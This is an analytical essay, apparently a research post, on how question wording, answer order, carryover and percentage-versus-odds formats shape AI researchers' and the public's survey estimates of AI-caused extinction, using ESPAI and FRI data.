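"Extremely bad" should get higher probabilities than extinction or disempowerment, because it also covers other disasters, such as a worldwide tyranny that lasts for centuries. But the estimates for it are about 7 percentage points lower, so the two sets of answers are inconsistent.

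Grace and colleagues emphasise how similar the answers are. They suggest that most of the probability on "extremely bad" might be for extinction or something comparable, as Grace had also guessed after the 2022 round. AI Impacts had added the extinction questions that year to find out what respondents meant by "extremely bad". The guess may well be correct, but the means can't support it. To estimate how much of the probability on "extremely bad" is for lesser disasters, one would subtract the mean for extinction from the mean for "extremely bad", but the mean for extinction is higher.

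The shares in the last row show that this isn't only a matter of averages. Software randomly chose who got the general version, so about 38% of that group should also have given "extremely bad" at least 10%. But 47% of them gave extinction or disempowerment at least 10%. So at least 9 researchers in 100, give or take a few for chance, must have given the supposedly narrower outcome 10% or more and the broader one less than 10%. The real number could be much higher, because anyone who did the reverse would offset someone who did this in the totals.

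If these 9 people only moved from 5% to 10%, the mean would rise by less than half a point. Most of the 7.2-point gap between the means must therefore come from researchers who gave much higher probabilities in the second question, whether or not they crossed 10%.

### Fitting the pull toward equal shares

Equal shares are 20% in the five-outcome question and 50% in a question about one event. If both questions described the same catastrophe, and respondents had the same w and the same unbiased probability q for both, the two means would satisfy these equations:

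9% = w × 1/5 + (1 − w) × q

16.2% = w × 1/2 + (1 − w) × q

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 7.2% = 0.3w, so w is 0.24. Equal shares then account for 4.8 of the 9 percentage points in the first mean. The remaining 4.2 points equal 0.76q, so q is about 5.5%. On this reading, researchers' average belief is about 5.5%, and both published means are too high.

The values of w and q don't stay roughly the same from year to year. The 2022 means were 14% and 15.7%, which give a w of about 0.06 and a q of about 13.6%. Two equations with two unknowns always have some solution, so the fit in either year is no evidence for the model. Similar values in both years would have been evidence for it.

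Chance could explain some of the change. If the five-outcome answers varied about as much as the others, the 2022 data are compatible with a w between 0 and 0.19 and the 2023 data with a w between 0.19 and 0.29, so the ranges barely touch. Taken at face value, the two solutions mean that researchers' real estimate of the risk fell by more than half in fourteen months while their reliance on equal shares quadrupled, which was just enough to keep the answers to the extinction-or-disempowerment question almost constant. Such a coincidence is very hard to believe.

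The estimate of w also depends on which version of the question is used for comparison. Using the version about human inability to control AI instead of the general one gives a w of 0.22 for 2022 and 0.35 for 2023. Using the version limited to 100 years, which exists only for 2023, gives 0.18. These versions describe narrower events, so they aren't proper substitutes, but changing a few words can move the estimate by as much as the difference between the years.

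The medians are also evidence against the model. Both are 5%, and a single w and q can produce 5% with both two and five categories only if w is zero and q is 5%. If everyone had a w of 0.24, nobody could give less than 4.8% in the five-outcome question or less than 12% in the two-outcome question. But in 2023, 42% of respondents gave "extremely bad" less than 5%, and 53% gave extinction or disempowerment less than 10%.

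The published answers also don't fit a strong bias in a minority of researchers and none in the rest. In the extreme case, 24 researchers in 100 would always give equal shares, answering 20% to the five-outcome question and 50% to the question about extinction or disempowerment. Another ten in 100 gave "extremely bad" at least 25%, and presumably gave a similar or higher number to extinction or disempowerment. About a third of researchers would then be above 24% on that question, but the spread of the published answers shows that at most a quarter were. A weaker bias in a larger minority is still possible.

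Fox and Clemen found that the pull toward equal shares weakens as people know more, so researchers who had thought more about the subject should give closer answers to the two questions. In 2023, their answers were further apart. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave "extremely bad" a median of 5% and extinction or disempowerment a median of 9%, while those who had thought little about it gave both 5%. (A table in Grace and colleagues' paper shows 71% of the first group giving "extremely bad" more than 10%, which must be a mistake, since the group's median was 5%.) Support theory explains this gap better, because people with more evidence for a catastrophe may neglect the alternatives more when a question doesn't list them. But people who have thought a lot about a danger don't necessarily know a lot about it, and medians of round numbers are a poor basis for choosing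 between theories.

Equal shares may still be part of the explanation, but the data rule out a fixed correction, such as always subtracting 24% of an equal share from ESPAI's answers.

### Other differences between the two questions

ESPAI didn't randomly assign people to a question with five categories or one with two. In 2023 it asked nearly everyone both questions, and in both rounds the questions differed in several ways besides the number of categories.

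Only the five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist, which makes the gap harder to explain and affects the fit. If researchers thought HLMI had an 80% chance of ever arriving, and that only HLMI could cause the catastrophe, w would be 0.26 for 2023 and 0.13 for 2022. These assumptions more than double the 2022 figure, and the survey provides no way to check them.

A second difference is that the answers for the five outcomes must add up to 100%. In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, each outcome has a box that starts at 0, with a running total underneath, so giving "extremely bad" another point means taking one from another outcome. The extinction question appears later in the survey with one box and no total, so respondents can type 20% without considering what makes up the other 80%. The Tel Aviv physicians, whose separate answers about one patient added up to 164%, show how much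 this can matter. The boxes could also lower the answers for "extremely bad" for a reason unrelated to probability, since someone who has distributed 100 points among the first four outcomes can leave the last box untouched, and it will count as 0%.

Asking about each of the five outcomes in a separate question, without requiring the answers to total 100%, would help to isolate this. The five means would add up to 136% if the 2023 fit were right, and to about 109% if the 2022 fit were right.

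The labels are a third difference, and they could explain the entire 7.2-point gap in 2023 without any bias. Researchers who expect machines to take over and treat people well may count disempowerment under "on balance bad" or even higher up the list. "On balance bad" had a mean of 18%, so the gap would be explained if 40% of that was for disempowerment. Giving human extinction as the example of the worst category might encourage this by making that category seem narrower.

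But the labels were the same in 2022, when the gap was only 1.7 points, or a tenth of the probability respondents gave to "on balance bad". The assumption about HLMI and the required total hadn't changed either. Features of the two questions that stayed the same can't easily explain why the gap quadrupled.

The sample did change, growing to include four more publication venues, and AI Impacts also changed some of the survey's order and flow. The new venues probably aren't responsible, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample where they checked. Public discussion had changed too. Two widely signed open letters about AI appeared in 2023, one about extinction risk, and some researchers may have formed an estimate of "extinction from AI" that they didn't connect with a category on a five-point list. This is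 speculation, but part of it could be tested using the individual answers.

### What the individual answers could show

AI Impacts has published anonymized answers for both rounds. Many researchers answered both types of question, so an analyst can compare the two numbers each of them gave instead of group averages. Several of the explanations predict different results for that comparison.

An analyst could count the people who split the probability evenly. They would have put 20% in each of the five boxes and, if they did the same with two possibilities, 50% in the other question. If researchers counted disempowerment as "on balance bad", those with the biggest gaps between their two answers should have given that category more than other researchers did. If the boxes' starting value caused the gaps, they should be concentrated among people who gave "extremely bad" exactly 0% and later typed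 a positive number. A quarter of the 2022 respondents gave "extremely bad" 0%, so this group is large enough to matter.

Comparing each person's answers to the two questions would also remove one source of noise. Some researchers are much more pessimistic than others, which adds uncertainty when comparing averages from different groups but cancels out when comparing each person with themselves. Answering the first question could still influence the second answer. Respondents who remember typing 5% may repeat it to be consistent, in which case the gap between the questions would be larger among people who saw only one of them.

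### Four milder outcomes and one catastrophe

The list has one category for catastrophe and four for everything else. It resembles a rating scale, with two good outcomes, a neutral one and two bad ones, but a survey could just as well merge the good and neutral outcomes into "not bad". An equal split among the three remaining outcomes would give "extremely bad" 33% instead of 20%, and with the 2023 values for w and q, its mean would rise from 9% to 12.2%.

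The milder outcomes may also differ in how much probability they draw from the worst one. The diagnoses that Redelmeier and colleagues added to their list seemed to draw most from gastroenteritis, their closest alternative. The closest alternative to "extremely bad" is "on balance bad". A worried researcher asked only about extinction has to express all of that worry in one number. With five outcomes, the same researcher can assign most of it to "on balance bad" and leave a few percentage points for the worst case. This shift may be reasonable, since the milder category may remind people that AI could turn out badly without ending humanity.

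The equal-share formula ignores such similarities. With the 2023 values, it predicts that removing either "on balance good" or "on balance bad" from the list would raise "extremely bad" to 10.2%. If similarity matters, removing "on balance bad" should have the larger effect. Researchers could test this by randomly giving a third of respondents each shortened list and the remaining third the original.

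A more useful change would be to split "extremely bad" into three outcomes: human extinction, permanent disempowerment with survivors, and other extremely bad results. Three of the seven categories would then be catastrophes, with a combined equal share of 43%. The table shows the total probability of catastrophe that the formula predicts under each of the two fits and, for comparison, the effect of splitting "extremely good" into three.

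| Design | Equal share for catastrophe | Using the 2023 fit | Using the 2022 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the catastrophe | 50% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| Five outcomes | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| Worst outcome split into three | 43% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| Best outcome split into three | 14% | 7.6% | 13.7% |

Splitting the worst category should therefore raise the total for catastrophe by 5.5 points if the 2023 fit is right, but by only 1.3 if the 2022 fit is. If the 2,704 people who answered in 2023 were divided into two groups, the larger rise would be unmistakable, but the smaller one could easily be missed. Support theory also predicts a rise, because people who had thought only of extinction would see disempowerment listed separately and might think of evidence for it that they had overlooked. To separate the two explanations, a third group could see the same three kinds of catastrophe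 listed inside a single category. An equal split across the categories would still give catastrophe 20%, so any rise would have to come from the descriptions.

The split would also produce a probability for extinction alone, which ESPAI has never measured. That number would need to be interpreted with care, because with seven categories and a w of 0.24, a researcher who believes extinction has a 1% chance would report 4.2%, and most of that figure would come from the number of categories. Respondents could instead answer the five-outcome question and then say how much of their figure for "extremely bad" is for extinction, but if they divide that figure into three, their answers may be pulled toward one third of it.

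## The order of answer options and of questions

ESPAI's five-outcome question starts with "extremely good" and ends with "extremely bad". Someone who reads the list from the top considers four milder futures, and may assign most of the 100%, before reaching human extinction. Survey researchers have long known that the order of options can change people's answers. Earlier questions in a survey can also change them.

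### Why an option's position can matter

Whether early or late options benefit may depend on how people receive the list. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, expect early options to gain in a written list (a primacy effect). People judge the other options against the first ones, and they think harder about the first ones because they have fewer options in mind at that point. Many people also settle for the first answer that seems good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts people's thinking about the previous one, and the longest pause comes after the last, so late options should gain (a recency effect).

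Krosnick and Alwin tested only the prediction about written lists. In the 1984 General Social Survey, interviewers showed American adults a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked them to choose the three most desirable. Of these adults, 905 saw the standard order and 446 saw the reverse. The table gives the percentage who chose each of the six qualities that moved between the top three and bottom three places.

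| Quality | Near the top | Near the bottom | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 points |
| Has good manners | 26.4% | 10.1% | 16.3 points |
| Considerate of others | 39.5% | 24.9% | 14.6 points |
| A good student | 16.4% | 6.5% | 9.9 points |
| Interested in how and why things happen | 24.9% | 17.9% | 7.0 points |
| Tries hard to succeed | 19.1% | 14.6% | 4.5 points |

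Qualities gained an average of 11.6 points from being near the top of the card. Honesty was the most popular in both orders, but good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh when listed last.

The effect was much weaker in two situations that resemble ESPAI. When the same people went on to choose the three least important qualities, the order made almost no difference, perhaps because they now knew the list and had fewer options left. Education also mattered. Among people with some college education and a good score on a vocabulary test, only one of the six differences was statistically significant. (Better-educated people got the standard order somewhat more often, so the assignment wasn't purely random. Krosnick and Alwin think this made the overall effect look smaller than it was.)

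Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge that many other experiments found no effect of order. In *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992) describe the field's findings as apparently inconsistent, and say nobody had specified well when to expect primacy and when to expect recency. One complication is that extra thought should help an option only if people think of reasons for it. A researcher who finds human extinction far-fetched might think of more objections to it if that option came first.

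The direction of a rating scale can matter for the same reasons. On a scale that starts with the best outcome, someone hesitating between "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" will read "on balance good" first and may choose it before considering the other. Researchers have been reversing such scales since at least the 1960s, and they usually find that answers shift a little toward the end that comes first.

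### From best to worst in every survey

The 2022 questionnaire published by AI Impacts lists the five outcomes from best to worst and doesn't mention a reversed version. Müller and Bostrom's original survey and the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues use the same order. Grace and colleagues describe the randomized wordings and answer formats in detail but don't mention the order of the outcomes. Some respondents may still have seen a different order, because Grace and colleagues note that some blocks of questions had further randomization that their diagram of the survey omits.

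Surveys of the public sometimes randomize the order of answer options. GovAI's *Appendix B* contains the questionnaire from an AI governance research group's survey of 2,000 American adults. The answers to a question about which technologies use AI appeared in random order, except for "none of the above", which always came last. But the question about how likely AI is to cause widespread harm within ten years used a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the questionnaire doesn't indicate that any respondents saw it reversed. A primacy effect, in which respondents favor the options they see first, would lower the estimates on that scale.

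Nobody seems to have measured how the order of the outcomes affects the probability people give to an AI catastrophe, so any estimate of this effect has to be an extrapolation from other kinds of question.

### How large the effect could be

Dividing 100% among five outcomes should be less sensitive to order than picking three qualities from 13. Respondents can't stop at the first acceptable outcome, because their numbers have to add up to 100%. The list is short, and the running total encourages people to go back and adjust. AI researchers are also much more like the educated group in the General Social Survey than like its average respondent.

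However, dividing up a fixed total can create an order effect of its own. Suppose a researcher would separately judge the five outcomes, from best to worst, at 20%, 30%, 25%, 20% and 15%. These add up to 110%, a mild case of subadditivity. If the researcher fills in the boxes from the top, the first four take 95% and leave 5% for "extremely bad". If the list is reversed, "extremely bad" gets 15% and "extremely good" gets the remaining 10%. Scaling all five down proportionally would give "extremely bad" 13.6%. If one researcher in five filled in the boxes this way with similar numbers, reversing the list would raise the mean for "extremely bad" by 2 percentage points.

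The General Social Survey suggests a rough upper limit on the effect of order. Moving a quality from the bottom of the card to the top raised its share from 20.4% to 32% on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The same factor would raise ESPAI's 2023 mean for "extremely bad" from 9% to about 15%. A factor of 1.2, which seems more realistic for researchers filling in five boxes, would raise it to 10.6%. The mean could fall slightly if seeing extinction first mainly made people think of objections. The effect therefore plausibly lies between a slight fall and a rise of about 6 points, and a rise of 1 or 2 points is a reasonable guess.

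The median would be harder to move. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%, and 58% gave it at least 5%. Reversing the list would raise the median from 5% to 10% only if another 12 in 100 respondents moved up to 10% or more. It would lower the median below 5% only if about 8 in 100 moved below 5%.

If the effect of order were at the top of the range, it would account for most of the 7.2-point gap between the two types of question in 2023, but not for the much smaller gap in 2022, when the order was the same.

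ESPAI could easily test for an order effect by reversing the list of outcomes for half of the respondents. Krosnick and Alwin consider randomizing the order for each person but point out that this would improve only the averages, while individual answers would all still be distorted. Shuffling ESPAI's outcomes completely would also break up the scale from good to bad, which probably helps people to understand the labels. Reversing the list would preserve the scale. With the 2,704 people who answered in 2023, the difference between the two groups' means would have a standard error of at most about 0.9 percentage points, assuming the answers vary no more than those to the extinction-or-disempowerment question. An effect of 6 points would be obvious, and one of 2 points would have a better than even chance of reaching statistical significance.

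### How earlier questions affect later ones

Earlier questions change what people have in mind when they answer later ones. Their answers may move toward the earlier subject (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). After several questions about AI-made viruses, a researcher taking the survey might find a catastrophe easier to imagine and give it a higher probability. The same questions could instead make extinction look remote by comparison with an ordinary epidemic. People may also start from a number they have just given and adjust it too little for the new question.

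Two of the experiments on splitting and listing outcomes also tested such effects. Hill's search planners barely changed their overall estimates after considering five ways out of the search area. In Ding and Feldman's replication, the wording of the IBM question seemed to matter only for people who saw that question first, although the evidence for this was mixed. Neither result suggests that earlier questions could double a probability, but the studies didn't ask about anything like extinction.

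Carryover might help explain why ESPAI's forecasts of HLMI depend so much on the answer format. In the AI Impacts questionnaire, respondents who give dates start with the date for a 10% chance, and those who give probabilities start with the chance within 10 years. Both groups therefore start with their lowest number, but adjusting too little from it makes the forecast earlier in the first group and later in the second. If someone who expects a 10% chance after 5 years and a 50% chance after 25 moves only 80% of the way from the first answer to the second, they will put the 50% date at 21 years, which is too early. With the same adjustment, someone who believes the chance is 10% within 10 years and 40% within 20 would answer 34% for 20 years, which makes the forecast later. The reported gap is in this direction, with 17 years for respondents who gave dates and 34 for those who gave probabilities.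 If carryover is responsible, starting with the 90% date or the 40-year probability should shrink the gap or even reverse it.

Some of the gap may also come from the curve-fitting, which involves several judgment calls (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

### Everyday risks before extinction

In 2023, about half of respondents (1,345) rated how much concern eleven AI-related scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they did this before they saw the five-outcome question. Katja Grace mentions this order to rebut the idea that people left because the survey dwelt on extinction. Because the software chose at random who rated the scenarios, researchers can also test whether rating them first changed answers to the five-outcome question.

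Respondents were most worried about false information such as deepfakes, which 86% thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next, at 79%. A smaller share, 73%, thought the same of a less everyday scenario, in which AI helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

Rating these scenarios could raise or lower the probability that respondents give to an "extremely bad" outcome. It could raise it because considering eleven dangers in a row may make AI seem more threatening in general, and one of those dangers, engineered viruses, could cause extinction. It could lower it because most of the scenarios fit better under "on balance bad", so respondents may think more of that category and assign less probability to the worst one. Neither effect would be partition dependence, because everyone still divides 100% among the same five outcomes.

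The scenarios probably explain at most a small part of the fall in the mean for "extremely bad", from 14% to 9%, in 2023, when they were introduced. If they had caused the whole fall, the half of respondents who rated them would have had to give "extremely bad" a mean of about 4% while the other half stayed at 14%. That would be a very large effect for one block of questions. The scenarios would also be expected to move probability mainly to "on balance bad", but that category gained only 1 point between the two surveys, while "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" gained 3 each.

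AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions in 2023. In the 2022 questionnaire, the block just before the five outcomes was about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that does its own research speeds up technological progress by a factor of ten or more. Answering those questions first could make both the best and the worst outcomes seem more likely. These influences can be separated by comparing random groups within the 2023 survey, but not by comparing the two years.

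Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. An analyst would only need to split the public answers to the five-outcome question by whether the person had rated the scenarios. The half who had not rated them saw different questions at that stage, so the comparison would measure the effect of the scenarios relative to those questions, not relative to no questions at all.

GovAI's survey might allow a similar test with the public. Each person judged five global risks, one at a time, drawn at random from a list of 15 that included nuclear weapons, food crises and AI. If the data record the sequence, an analyst could check whether people rated AI as less likely to cause widespread harm after a question about weapons of mass destruction. Only 573 people judged AI, and about 115 of them would have seen it first, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

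### What comes just before the extinction question

The extinction-or-disempowerment question comes near the end, after respondents have thought about advanced AI for perhaps a quarter of an hour. In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, two blocks about safety come just before it. One summarizes an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI system with slightly wrong goals would try to protect itself and acquire resources, and could produce results that nobody wanted. The other is the question about prioritizing AI safety research, whose examples include research on "long-term existential risks from AI systems".

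In 2023, 1,322 people answered the first question about Russell's argument and 1,329 answered the one about safety research. The total of 2,651 is almost exactly the number who finished the survey (2,650, according to the journal version by Grace and colleagues), so it looks as if nearly everyone got one block or the other. If the order was the same as in 2022, half of the researchers read a case for worrying about AI just before they gave their probability of extinction or disempowerment, and the other half read the phrase "existential risks".

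Russell's argument should have the stronger effect, since it gives a reason. Of those who read it, 54% thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Under support theory, recently reading that evidence should make respondents judge a catastrophe more likely. This effect could also contribute to the 7.2-point gap between the two types of question, because respondents reached the five outcomes before either safety block.

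However, the argument would need a very large effect to produce the whole gap. The half who read it would have had to give extinction or disempowerment a mean of 23.4%, and the other half 9%. This should be easy to check with the public data, because the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about 0.9 points with all three versions of the question combined.

Russell's argument is about losing control of AI, so it might also help explain why the version about "human inability to control" AI got higher answers than the general one. If so, the 3.2-point difference between the versions should be larger among people who had read the argument. This test is much weaker because it compares two differences from smaller groups. Its standard error would be about 2.4 points, so it would detect only a strong interaction.

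The phrase "existential risks" may have influenced the other half, so comparing the halves can't show what researchers would have said without any preparation. Finding that out would require asking some respondents the extinction-or-disempowerment question first.

### Two answers from the same person

When the same people answer both types of question, their first answer may influence their second. The *FAQ* by AI Impacts describes the five-outcome question as "another check on their views", but someone who typed 5% for "extremely bad" may want to be consistent when a similar question appears later. Suppose the second answer is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.3 on the first answer and 0.7 on what the person would have said otherwise. If the mean was 9% for the first question and 16.2% for the second, researchers who saw only the second question would have given a mean of 19.3%. The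 true gap between the questions would be 10.3 percentage points instead of 7.2.

Other questions come in between, which should weaken respondents' memory of their first number, but the public data can't show how much carryover remained. Many people presumably typed the same number twice, and they could have done so because they were repeating themselves or because they sincerely believed both answers. Reversing the question order for a random half of respondents would distinguish these explanations, since carryover would then pull the answers for "extremely bad" toward the higher figure.

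Fewer people also reach a question at the end. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If less worried respondents had been more likely to drop out, the extinction-or-disempowerment answers would have been too high relative to the five-outcome answers, mainly in 2022. The gap between the two sets of answers was smaller that year, so dropouts probably did not cause it.

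In the 2022 questionnaire, the question about how much thought people have given to smarter-than-human machines comes after the one about their probability of extinction. Someone who has answered 30% may feel they should report "a lot" of thought to justify it, while someone who has answered 1% may feel freer to admit to very little. In 2023, the median estimate was 9% among those who said they had thought a lot and 5% among those who said they had thought little. If that survey kept the same order, the order could explain part of the difference. Asking about prior thought at the start would avoid this problem, but it would also reveal the topic.

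## Percentages, odds and answer ranges

ESPAI's respondents answer the extinction-or-disempowerment question by typing a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, asked members of the public about human extinction first in percentages and then in odds. The median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the answer format would affect ESPAI's estimates far more than any change to the wording or the list of categories.

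### One group, two answers

In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes. It also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with FRI. The graduates gave percentages for the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100, both from any cause and because of AI.

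*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how FRI then went back to the same group. Participants first saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated each risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X.

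| Event by 2100 | Median percentage | Median odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both questions were about extinction, so the 2% isn't comparable with ESPAI's 5%, which includes disempowerment.

The median for AI was a similar fraction of the median for all causes in both formats, 40% in the first and 50% in the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost none of how large any of the dangers is.

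*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) uses the result to argue against that survey, citing it as a case where the wording of a question changed the estimate 750,000-fold. One of the report's authors replied that this confuses a problem in measuring small probabilities with framing in general, which is mainly about how a question is phrased. The distinction is useful here because participants judged the same event both times, but the way they gave their answers and what they read first changed.

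Neither of the two main psychological mechanisms predicts such a drop. Under support theory, the same description should bring the same evidence to mind, unless the examples add more. The pull toward equal shares could have raised the first answer, but the "1 in X" format also leaves two possibilities, extinction or no extinction, so the same pull should have raised the second answer just as much.

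### Four changes at once

The scale changed from percentages to odds of the form "1 in X". A percentage box suggests whole numbers from 0 to 100, which are coarse for small probabilities because the smallest above zero is 1%. Odds are coarse for large probabilities because no whole number X gives a value between 1 in 2 and 1 in 1, so someone who thinks extinction is 70% likely would have to type "1 in 1.4".

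*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies, such as 5 in every 1,000, for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent who made this mistake might enter a larger X to express more worry, and so report a smaller risk. This could explain some of the tiny answers in the FRI survey, though a great many respondents would have to make the mistake to move the median so far.

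The odds format also made very small probabilities easier to enter, because the X in "1 in X" has no upper limit and each extra zero takes one keystroke. This isn't inherent to odds, since a survey could invite people to type percentages like 0.0001%, or offer a menu of odds that stops at 1 in 1,000.

The third change was the list of examples, and the fourth was that participants had already answered the question once. Someone who says 5%, then gets a short lesson on rare events and is asked again, may conclude that the first answer was too high.

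Four randomly chosen groups who had not answered before would separate the scale from the examples:

| Scale | Rare examples | Everyday examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Death by lightning: 0.0003% | A die landing on five: 17% |
| 1 in X | Death by lightning: 1 in 300,000 | A die landing on five: 1 in 6 |

If the examples caused the drop, answers should be low in both groups that saw examples of rare events. If the odds format caused it, answers should be low in both groups that answered in odds. A fifth group that saw no examples would show which list of examples changed people's answers.

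### Examples can inform or anchor

People can learn something relevant to the question from an example, but they can also anchor on it, meaning that they start from its number and stay near it whether or not it is relevant.

Karger demonstrated the first in a conversation with the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. Karger told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. An anchor would have pulled her toward 1 in 300,000, but she went well past it because of this reasoning.

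The lightning example can teach people how small 1 in 300,000 is, but it is no evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. FRI's follow-up suggests that anchoring played a part. Karger says the team later gave the public a different list, without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number on it. Both medians in the original experiment were also within a factor of three of 1 in 10 million, the odds listed for a newborn becoming president.

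Karger suggests that people who copy the lowest number may be badly calibrated, or may be using it to say that the risk is very low. On the second reading, their answer only ranks the risk as less likely than anything on the list, and there is no more reason to treat the 1 in 15 million as their real probability than the 5%.

A third format gives another level of risk. FRI asked the college graduates to predict the year of human extinction, and Williams reports a median of 2500. If they thought extinction was as likely as not by that date, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 11%. On the same assumptions, a chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 would put the date roughly 800 million years away. The predicted year therefore agrees much better with the percentages than with the odds, but it may be no more trustworthy. A reader of Williams's summary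 suggested that people had pictured a disaster or two and given a year for it without thinking about probabilities. Williams also points out that the same people expected only 9 billion more births before extinction, which is too few even if it happens in 2500.

### Whether "5%" can mean "one in a million"

In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies to the experiment. She describes the worry that researchers who aren't used to probabilities type 5% when they mean something like 0.0001%. She thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem for ESPAI, for several reasons.

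The effect is extreme and surprising, and to her knowledge it had been seen only once. FRI's second list of examples doesn't change this much, because the same team tried it on the same public sample.

She also finds 5% an odd way to express one in a million, since someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%. This is sensible, but people don't always choose numbers that way. Karger recalls that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, and that it wasn't zero, "maybe like 15%". Khan may have believed exactly that, but some people may pick a number such as 5% because it sounds low for a percentage.

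The FRI medians don't show whether people who first said 5% later gave tiny odds. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%. In the second format, the first three give odds of 1 in 15 million or less, and the other two repeat their first answers. The median falls from 5% to 1 in 15 million or less, although only one person moved from 5% to a tiny number. The mean falls only from 9.2% to 8%. This example fits Grace's view that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for much smaller numbers. FRI's individual answers would show how many people who first said 5% or more later gave tiny odds.

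Grace's third argument is that many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more, and it is hard to believe that they were also trying to write a minuscule number. If their answers were sincere and the 5% answers weren't, the true distribution would have many people above 10% and hardly anyone around 5%, which would be strange.

That argument works better for the mean than for the median. In 2023, 53% of the researchers who answered the general version of the question gave a figure below 10%. If they all meant practically zero, the median would fall from 5% to practically zero. But if almost all of them typed 5% or less, they contributed at most about 2.7 of the 16.2 points in the mean, so the mean would still be around 13.5%. A sizeable minority would still see a large risk, but the claim that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk depends on taking small percentages literally.

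Finally, Grace argues that if people really believed lower numbers, those who thought more about AI risk would compare it with other rare events and lower their estimates. Yet researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. I find this the weakest of her arguments, because people who already consider the danger serious are more likely to keep thinking about it. People who follow the debate also mostly see estimates given as percentages, and may never have compared their own with the odds of being struck by lightning.

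Grace adds that even if the effect turned out to be common, the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable. The experiment can't test whether they are, since nobody knows the true probability of extinction.

The second format might well affect AI researchers less than it affected the public, because they use very small numbers in their work and many had an estimate of this risk before the survey. But even a much weaker effect would matter. If the format lowered researchers' estimates by a factor of 100 instead of 750,000, a median of 5% would become 1 in 2,000. FRI had not yet tried the second format on experts or skilled forecasters when Rodriguez and Harris published the interview.

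### Better ways to ask about small probabilities

People tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until somebody asks about them, and then give them too much weight. Morris (2023), writing with FRI in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, calls this a "Heisenberg effect" because asking about the risk changes how large it seems. Every survey question about extinction has this problem, whatever its format.

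FRI planned to test a method that asks people for a series of comparisons instead of a number. They say whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning, then compare it with something rarer or more common. Stan Pinsent, a reader of the plan, proposed first asking for the order of magnitude (is X in the tens, the hundreds or the thousands?) and narrowing it down from there. His version doesn't depend on what people know about lightning, but the options could still suggest what a reasonable answer is.

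Researchers can check such methods on events whose frequency they know, such as Karger's examples of deaths from lightning or a falling fridge. In 2024 he described a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others. Only a few hundred people had taken part by then, and Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up. A method that works for lightning may also fail for extinction, which has no record of past cases. Karger suggests moving from one kind of question to the other in steps, for instance by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning in 50 years' time, when past frequencies are still relevant but less so.

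ESPAI could adopt a simpler check straight away. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises giving a number in more than one format. When a researcher types 5%, the survey could display "that is 1 in 20" and let them revise their answer. Someone who meant "very unlikely" might notice the mismatch, and the survey would not have suggested another number.

### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

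People who answer in percentages usually choose 0, 1, 5, 10 or a multiple of ten. A researcher who believes 3% may type 1% or 5%, and one who believes 7% may type 5% or 10%. These errors partly cancel in a mean but not in a median, as the jump in ESPAI's median from 5% to 10% showed. Round odds are further apart than round percentages. Someone who thinks in powers of ten has no round answer between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, so a small change of opinion can alter the answer tenfold.

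A survey answer of 50% doesn't always mean that the respondent thinks the event is as likely as not. *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, 1999) examined why studies that let people type any probability often find too many answers of exactly 50. It concluded that many of these people have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and mean that they have no idea. Averaging the responses counts theirs as estimates of a 50% probability.

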